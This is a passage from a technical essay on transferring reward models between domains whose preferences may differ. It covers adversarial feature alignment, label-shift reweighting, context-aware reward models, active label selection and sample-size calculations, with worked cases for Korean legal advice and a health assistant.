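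About 10% of the resulting news summaries followed the larger model's stock pattern, with phrases such as "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of human-written ones. A language model also judged the summaries, and its judgments may favor the larger model's style in cases where news readers might not.

Another of their tests shows how much results can depend on the training method when the preferences stay the same. An OLMo assistant trained on pseudo-labels for safety gave acceptable responses to 95.6% of prompts about violence. Further training with DPO on the same pseudo-labels cut this to 63.1%, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%. Without the KTO and ORPO results, someone might have blamed the pseudo-labels for the drop.

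### The missing experiment

None of these experiments adversarially aligns a reward model across two domains whose preferences are known to conflict. Wu and Choudhury aligned reward models and improved their accuracy, but their clearest successes came from domains whose preferences agreed by construction. The datasets that Le and colleagues used may conflict, but anchoring doesn't align domains. Colored MNIST has a known reversal, but it consists of images, and the methods tested on it received no target data.

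A direct test would deliberately create the conflict within one set of comparisons. Researchers could randomly divide the comparisons into two domains and rewrite the prompts in one to sound like support chats. They would then pick a quality on which many replies differ, such as formality, and find the comparisons in the target domain that it decides. Flipping 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels on those comparisons would show how the harm grows. Randomizing the order of the replies would keep label proportions at 50/50 in both domains, and the version with no flipped labels would show how much error comes from unstable training or a poor match between the domains.

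For each share of reversed preferences, researchers would compare the unchanged source model with DIAL at several alignment weights. One version of DIAL should use a critic that reads both replies together, because list-level alignment helped on a search dataset where item-level alignment hurt. They should report accuracy on the source, on target comparisons where preferences agree, and on those where they conflict. A new classifier trained on the final features would measure how much of the domain cue remained.

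Alignment may do little added harm before the models receive any target labels. The results are more informative after the researchers provide a few hundred target labels and refit only the reward head. In theory, a model could then serve both domains if it kept a usable domain cue, but not if its features were fully aligned and matched replies by meaning. If the DIAL model recovered as well as the unaligned one, partial alignment would be less harmful in practice than in theory.

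Artificial reversals are cleaner than real ones, so a second test should use human disagreements, possibly from the Community Alignment prompts that at least ten people judged. Researchers could look for groups of annotators who consistently choose opposite responses, then have them judge the pairs again to check that the difference is stable. These pairs would probably be too few to train a reward model, but they could serve as the test set.

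## When a reward model can be transferred safely, and what to do otherwise

Until someone runs such experiments, a developer has to judge each transfer separately. Domain-invariant features are safe if four conditions hold. A developer can check some of these with unlabelled text, but the most important one requires target labels or a good reason to expect agreement.

### The four conditions

A reward model can be transferred safely only if people in both domains judge matched comparisons the same way. Where they disagree, a model with fully aligned features can satisfy only one group. Unlabelled support chats can't reveal this disagreement. If it exists, the model needs information about whose preferences to predict, and labels from which to learn those preferences.

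The features must also keep whatever preferences depend on. Alignment might discard whether a question is serious, for example, or whether a reply mentions a warranty. A developer can test for such losses without preference labels by having a language model mark which replies mention a warranty, then training a small classifier to predict those marks, once from the aligned features and once from the original ones. If the classifier is much less accurate with the aligned features, alignment has removed the information or made it hard to extract. This test finds only losses the developer thought to look for. For a broader check, the developer can freeze the aligned features and refit the reward head on target labels, as Johansson and colleagues did with digits, then do the same with the original features. If the original features give better results, the developer should weaken the alignment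 or store the lost information elsewhere in the model.

When a company uses the score itself, such as to block replies below a threshold, label proportions must be the same in both domains, or the developer must correct for the difference. For ranking two replies to the same prompt, randomizing their order is enough.

Finally, alignment must match pairs of replies as well as single replies, because the two domains can contain similar replies but pair them differently. To check this, a developer can train a classifier to tell source pairs from target pairs using the features of both replies. If the classifier succeeds after alignment, the critic should take both replies as input, which requires a second reply to each target prompt.

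| Condition | Can a developer check it without target labels? | What secures it by construction |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups judge matched comparisons alike | No | A faithful translation of source comparisons, for readers who share the source's tastes |
| Features keep what preferences depend on | Partly, for qualities the developer can name | Leaving the original features unchanged |
| Label proportions agree | Partly, if replies with the same label look alike in both domains | Random order, for comparisons only |
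| Whole comparisons are aligned | Yes | Reusing the source pairs, as a translation does |

A reward model that scores translated responses can match the preferences of people who read the originals only if the translation preserves what those readers responded to. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested a reward model on non-English responses translated into English. It found the scores unreliable and suggests that translation had distorted the responses. Developers should therefore have bilingual readers check a sample of the translations, especially for tone.

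### Measuring agreement with 385 comparisons

Suppose the company draws comparisons at random from its support chats and asks one customer and one forum user to judge each. To estimate how often they agree, it needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

comparisons, where p is the true rate of agreement, e is the acceptable error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. For an error of 5 percentage points, n is therefore at most 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 384.2, so 385 comparisons are enough whatever the true rate. If the customer and the forum user agree on 270 of them, the estimate is 70%, with a range of about 65% to 75%.

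This sample is too small to measure agreement precisely on rare cases. If 5% of comparisons include a refusal, only about 19 of the 385 will, and the margin of error for those is 22 points. Even if the groups have opposite preferences on every refusal, overall agreement might fall only from 70% to 68%. The company needs another 385 comparisons that include a refusal, and another 385 for each other type of comparison where it suspects that preferences reverse. If it only needs to know which way the majority leans, 100 comparisons of each type are enough, because the 10-point margin of error can distinguish 30% agreement from 50%.

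Noise makes these figures harder to interpret. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of about 65% between annotators who judge the same pair of responses. If a customer and a forum user agree 65% of the time, then, their groups may have identical preferences. The company needs to know how often two people from the same group agree as well. Let a be that rate, c the rate of agreement across groups and R the reversal share. If both groups are equally consistent on every comparison, and a reversal simply swaps the majority and the minority, then

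c = a − R × (2a − 1), so R = (a − c) / (2a − 1)

With a = 65% and c = 62%, the reversal share R is 10%, so a difference of only 3 points in agreement can mean a reversal on one comparison in ten. An error of 5 points in c becomes an error of about 17 points in R. To estimate R to within 5 points, the company would need nearly 4,300 comparisons, even if it knew a exactly.

Asking several people from each group about the same comparison also helps. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators per comparison. If two people from the same group agree 65% of the time, each sides with the group's majority about 77% of the time, and a majority vote among five of them matches it about 92% of the time. Two such votes from the same group would agree 85% of the time, so 385 comparisons would give R to within about 7 points. This takes ten judgments per comparison,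 five from each group, but it also identifies which comparisons the groups differ on, which single judgments can't do.

Some questions produce much less noise. For *CARE* (2025), a dataset of culture-related preferences, native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese judged responses to questions about their own cultures. Additional native speakers then judged the responses, and the judgments correlated highly in all five cultural categories. But the annotators were mostly international students, and the others had lived abroad. People who have never lived abroad might judge differently, and an audit that used similar annotators would miss the difference.

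The company could skip the forum users and compare its reward model's choices with customers' labels. That directly measures how well the model would work for customers. But if accuracy is low, the cause could be the model's own mistakes or differences in preference between forum users and customers, so the company won't know whether to improve the model or collect different labels.

### Training with and without the domain cue

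Once both domains have some labels, the developer can test whether a reward model needs to know the domain. The simplest test leaves the language model frozen and fits the reward head in two ways. Let z be the features of a reply, and let t be 0 on the forum and 1 in the support chat:

score = w·z + t × (v·z)

The weights w apply to everyone, and v is added for customers to account for how they differ from forum voters. In the toy version of the router example, w = (0.5, 2.0) and v = (0, −3.0), so customers have a weight of −1.0 on joking. The developer fits the model once with v free and once with v fixed at zero, then measures the accuracy of both versions on held-out comparisons from each domain. If the two groups' preferences agree, the version with v free should be no more accurate.

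A second version of the test measures the effect of alignment. The developer trains the whole model on both sets of labels, once with the critic and once without. In the earlier example with 70% shared preferences, the model trained with the critic would reach 85% accuracy in each domain, and the one trained without it would reach 100%. The gap will be smaller on real data, and part of it may come from unstable adversarial training, so the developer should repeat each run several times.

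The held-out set also has to be large enough to show which of two models is better. When both judge the same 385 comparisons, only those on which they disagree help to show this. If they disagree on 40, one model has to be right on at least 27 of them for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A gain from the cue doesn't prove that people disagree, because the cue may only stand in for something the features don't record, such as how serious a question is. If so, adding that feature should make the gain disappear. A null result is also ambiguous, because a few hundred target labels may be too few to estimate v when the model has 2,048 features. The developer can reduce this problem by replacing z with a short list of traits, such as the 32 that Movva and colleagues extracted from each dataset.

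### Correcting for different label proportions

If the two domains differ only in how often each label occurs, reweighting can correct the alignment. Tachet des Combes and colleagues base their method on a condition they call generalized label shift. Features z satisfy it if

P_source(z | y) = P_target(z | y) for every label y

Ordinary label shift requires the original inputs with a given label to have the same distribution in both domains, whereas here only their features have to match. Acceptable support replies can read very differently from acceptable forum replies, as long as the model gives them similar features. When the condition holds, a rule's joint error, meaning its source error rate plus its target error rate, is at most twice its source error rate on the label where it errs most often.

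To allow for the different proportions, the method aligns the target with a reweighted version of the source. Each source example with label y gets the weight

w_y = P_target(y) / P_source(y)

Under generalized label shift, the model's own predictions are enough to estimate the numerator without target labels. Let C be a table of how often each prediction occurs together with each true label in the source, and let μ list how often each prediction occurs in the target. Then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ.

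Take the earlier case where 90% of forum replies are acceptable. Suppose the model recognises 90% of acceptable replies and 80% of bad ones, and calls 55% of support replies acceptable. The equations are

0.81 × w_acceptable + 0.02 × w_bad = 0.55

0.09 × w_acceptable + 0.08 × w_bad = 0.45

The solution is w_acceptable = 0.56 and w_bad = 5. Multiplying these weights by the forum's proportions of 90% and 10% shows that half of the support replies are acceptable.

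Inverting C can magnify small errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the non-negative weights that bring Cw closest to μ, with the constraint that the reweighted proportions sum to 1. They start with all weights at 1 and update them after each pass through the data by averaging the old and new values. The domain classifier then compares the target with the reweighted source.

They tested this on 21 image-classification tasks. They also removed 70% of the source images from half the classes to make the proportions more uneven. The table shows accuracy for three settings. VisDA goes from synthetic images to real ones, and Office-Home covers everyday objects in several visual styles.

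| Setting | No adaptation | DANN | DANN with estimated weights | DANN with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, uneven source | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| Office-Home, uneven source | 51.3 | 51.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |

On the uneven versions, ordinary alignment lost most of its benefit, and reweighting restored much of it. In another 100 tasks built from handwritten digits, the weighted version of DANN beat the original every time, by 6.6 points on average. The researchers report each method's best test accuracy at any point in training. This overstates how well they would all do in practice, because a developer without target labels wouldn't know when to stop training.

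When comparisons are in random order, the label has to describe the reply rather than its position. In the earlier example, where an assistant should refuse 2% of staff requests and 20% of public ones, a suitable label is "the refusal should win". Comparisons where the refusal should win then get a weight of 10, and the rest get 0.82. Out of 20,000 staff comparisons, 400 would carry a fifth of the total weight, so a few labelling mistakes could have a large effect.

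Reweighting doesn't correct a reversal. If customers reverse every forum preference and the replies in each pair are randomly ordered, the predictions still split evenly between the two labels, so both weights come out as 1 and don't reveal the reversal. Even without a reversal, the weights can be wrong, because once the source error is zero and the features match under some set of weights, the estimate returns those weights. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted features is sufficient if each label has its own region of feature space, the same in both domains. A reversal violates that assumption because the region for "the first reply is more informal" has one label on the forum and the opposite label in the support chat.

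### Storing shared and private features separately

Another approach keeps the domain-specific information but puts it in a separate part of the model. Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, gave an image classifier one shared encoder for both domains and a private encoder for each. The training loss has four parts:

loss = task + α × reconstruction + β × difference + γ × similarity

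The task loss is computed on labelled source images. The reconstruction loss trains a decoder to rebuild each image from the sum of its shared and private features, so together these features must retain most of the image. The difference loss is the squared size of the product of the shared and private feature matrices. It is zero when the two sets of features are orthogonal, so minimizing it discourages the network from storing the same information in both. The similarity loss aligns the shared features across domains, using either a domain classifier or maximum mean discrepancy.

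Bousmalis and colleagues' method, when used with a domain classifier, beat ordinary adversarial alignment on all four digit and traffic-sign transfers. It raised accuracy from 70.7% to 82.7% on the transfer from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on traffic signs. They assume the domains differ mainly in things like noise, lighting and colour, and they used a small set of labelled target images to choose the settings for every method.

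Their classifier reads only the shared features, so copying the design into a reward model wouldn't help with the router joke. It would, however, keep information that a developer could use later. If warranties come up only in support chats, the private features could record them, and a few hundred customer labels could teach a new reward head to use them. Jokes are different. They occur in both domains, so the shared features would probably record them, and the difference loss would then push them out of the private ones. To reverse the preference, customers need their own weights on the shared features as well:

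customer score = (w + v)·z_shared + u·z_private

Learning v and u requires target labels. Reconstruction also offers less protection than it seems to. It uses the shared and private parts together, so it can succeed even when the shared part, which the classifier depends on, has lost information that the private part keeps.

### Giving the reward model the context

A developer who knows how the domains differ can describe the target domain in the reward model's input, for example by stating that the customer wants brief, serious instructions. Pitis and colleagues trained a context-aware reward model that was right 98.5% of the time on their test set when the context was a short statement of what matters, and 96.2% when it described the situation. Without context, it scored 51%. The reward model they started from scored 87% and 75% with the same contexts, so adding a description to an ordinary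 reward model helps but is less reliable than also training the model to use context.

Some models barely respond to context. When Pitis and colleagues stated that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should be rated higher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still favoured the normally preferred response 86.5% of the time on one benchmark. Their own model did so 29% of the time on that benchmark but 52% of the time on Chatbot Arena comparisons. A developer can run this test on any reward model before relying on a description of the target.

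Writing the description requires knowing what customers want. If nobody knows, a small number of labels may be enough to infer it. Pitis and colleagues created five fictional users and had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons according to each user's profile. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo some of those labels and asked it to infer the profile. The table shows how well their reward model predicted the users' other preferences, averaged over the five users.

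| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

For one user, accuracy without a profile was 31%, so the model's default predictions were mostly the opposite of that user's preferences. With 32 comparisons, accuracy rose to 76%. These preferences are a language model's consistent judgments of synthetic text, and real customers' judgments will be noisier and less uniform.

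A reward model can also use the labelled comparisons directly, without a written profile. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a person's next choice from several earlier ones. The weights don't change for a new person. A version of GPT-2 was right 92.5% of the time on simulated people like those in training, but 69.4% of the time on people with a different distribution of preferences.

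Their explanation concerns how the network summarises the examples. In a simplified transformer, the summary is the average of each choice (+1 or −1) multiplied by the difference in features, and a fixed matrix converts it into an estimate of the person's weights. With one feature, a difference of +1 or −1, and a true weight of θ, the average approaches tanh(θ/2). This is 0.46 for a person with θ = 1 and 0.96 for a person with θ = 4. Multiplying by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first person, but gives the second a weight of 2.1 instead of 4, which lowers the predicted preference from 98% to 89%. More examples don't remove the error, and with several features it can also change which reply ranks higher.

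Sun and colleagues conclude that binary labels are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to unseen preferences, but their proof covers only a single-layer transformer with simplified attention. Ordinary logistic regression could recover the weights from enough of the same labels, because how often someone chooses a reply shows how strongly they prefer it. The practical lesson is to test such a model on groups unlike those it was trained on.

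Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. In a standard model of decision-making, people accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences produce fast choices. Under this model, the average choice divided by the average response time equals twice the difference in scores, which a fixed matrix can convert correctly. Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on unfamiliar simulated people to 87.5%. In a real dataset of 42 people choosing between gambles on foods, accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples. Response times may be less informative for long replies, because people spend most of that time reading.

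### Choosing which comparisons to label

All of these remedies work better with target labels, but developers who can collect only a few must choose which comparisons to label. A common method picks the comparisons expected to most reduce uncertainty about the reward model's weights, which can waste labels on qualities that rarely matter in the target domain. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes picking questions according to how the reward will behave in the target domain. The algorithm samples many reward functions that fit the answers so far. For each possible question, it predicts how similarly the remaining candidates would rank target examples after an answer, and it asks the question expected to produce the most agreement. If two candidates differ only about sarcasm and support replies are never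 sarcastic, no question is needed to distinguish them. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot, this method did up to 85% better than the standard one at learning rewards that transfer. However, it assumes that the people answering have the preferences the developer wants to learn.

A cheaper source of labels may have different preferences. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, combine a few human labels with many from a language model acting as a judge. With X for the difference in features between two replies, they model the two kinds of label as

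P(human prefers the first) = σ(X·θ)

P(judge prefers the first) = σ(X·θ + W·a)

where W contains features on which the judge may deviate and a measures by how much. Suppose a judge likes long answers and the more detailed reply in every pair is also longer. Its choices then can't show whether detail or length was responsible. A useful comparison pairs a short detailed reply with a long vague one. The method measures the information left about human preferences as

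A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

where A is the information the labels would give if the judge's deviations were known, D is the information about those deviations, and C is the overlap between the two. It also gives more weight to errors that would change how an assistant behaves.

Du and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. They measured regret, which is how much an assistant trained on the learned reward would differ from one trained on a reference reward fitted to other human votes.

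| How the algorithm chose comparisons | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain prediction | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most information, ignoring the judge's deviations | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Most information, allowing for them | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Regret fell substantially, but accuracy hardly changed. Picking the comparisons the model was least sure of did worse than picking at random, possibly because people often disagree about those pairs. The best method also needs earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and judges, and Du and colleagues used 8,575 of these. In a simulation with too few of them, allowing for the judge's deviations gave worse results than ignoring them.

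The company could use the same equations to treat forum votes as a biased judge of what customers want. W would then contain the traits on which forum voters and customers may differ, such as jokes and slang, and the company would need some comparisons that both groups had labelled.

Other results also favour a simple approach. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random selection with a two-stage method that picks comparisons by the assistant's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward, and found random selection hard to beat. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, on crowd-sourced labels, none of the tested methods did better with questions it chose than with random ones. The paper suggests that the crowd contained several groups with different preferences, which its methods couldn't represent. A company's customers may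 well include such groups too.

Whatever method it uses, the company should keep its 385 audit comparisons separate and choose them at random. Comparisons selected for being informative aren't typical, so agreement on them doesn't show how often the groups agree overall.

### Which differences to keep

Keeping every domain cue can also mislead a reward model. Suppose most winning replies in the company's support data come from a newer version of its assistant, which happens to thank customers for getting in touch. A reward model with separate weights for the support chat may learn that thanks make a reply better. The forum votes could have corrected this error if both domains had shared the weight on thanks.

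Small samples make such accidents common. Suppose the developer checks 32 traits on 20 customer comparisons each, and customers don't care about any of them. About four traits will still win or lose at least 70% of their comparisons by chance. A false difference on a trait nobody cares about lowers accuracy only slightly, but an assistant trained on the scores will exaggerate the difference. A false difference that overrides a preference both groups share does as much harm as missing a real reversal.

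The developer can limit these errors by penalizing ‖v‖², the squared size of the differences between the groups' weights. This keeps customers' weights close to the forum's unless the labels strongly support a change. Anchoring applies a similar idea to the features. More strictly, the developer can allow differences only on traits it has tested and approved, much as Movva and colleagues let annotators' weights vary only for selected traits.

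Before approving a difference in preference, the developer should confirm that it is stable and ask people why they chose as they did. Customers who want shorter answers because they read on their phones have given a good reason to keep the difference. If customers prefer to be agreed with even when they are wrong, the company may leave that preference out, however consistent it is.

### English to Korean legal answers

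In the translation test by Wu and Choudhury, most of the conditions held because the translations kept the original votes and pairs. DIAL's accuracy on Korean legal advice was within 0.01 of that of the model trained on target labels, so alignment probably removed little that these labels depended on. Aligning the features is reasonable for Korean speakers who need advice on American law and share the forum's tastes, provided the translations pass a check.

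A service for people in Korea is a different case. Much of the forum's advice is based on American law, so its best answer about a rental deposit may be wrong there. Korean also marks politeness in its verb endings, and machine translation may use the wrong level or switch between levels, which would hide a quality readers care about. Real Korean questions also don't come with answer pairs that match the English ones.

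The service should therefore collect 385 comparisons on real Korean questions, with Korean lawyers judging accuracy and ordinary readers judging tone. Another 385 should cover questions whose answers depend on the country's law. If disagreement is limited to those questions, stating the country in the reward model's input may solve most of the problem, provided the model knows enough Korean law. If readers also disagree about tone, the model needs separate weights for Korean. The service should also test the English reward model unchanged, since it may already be good enough.

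### Forum votes to a health assistant

Suppose a health service wants to use Reddit votes to train an assistant for patients. Some preferences are likely to reverse, because Reddit voters favour definitive answers and slang, while a patient with chest pain may need a cautious answer in plain language. Forum comments also rarely contain refusals, because people who don't want to answer can just not post. The votes therefore contain little evidence about when a refusal is better. Adding Chatbot Arena votes would supply examples of refusals, but voters there strongly prefer other responses.

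The other conditions are doubtful too. If the service blocks replies below a certain score, differences in label proportions matter, and a threshold chosen using forum data could let through dangerous advice. Its chats usually contain one reply per question, so there are no pairs to align. Phrasing typical of a worried patient is also a domain cue that adversarial training would remove.

The service shouldn't align these domains. It could start with 1,155 comparisons labelled by clinicians: 385 random ones, 385 that include a refusal and 385 that pair a confident answer with a cautious one. Several clinicians should judge each comparison, because a single label is too noisy here. If the clinicians agree with forum users about practical detail and clear explanations, the reward model can keep the forum's weights for those qualities. The model should learn separate weights for refusals, certainty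 and humour, and the service should set its threshold using clinicians' ratings of single replies.

Even then, the reward model shouldn't be the only safeguard. After Movva and colleagues corrected the most relevant Arena labels, their reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.
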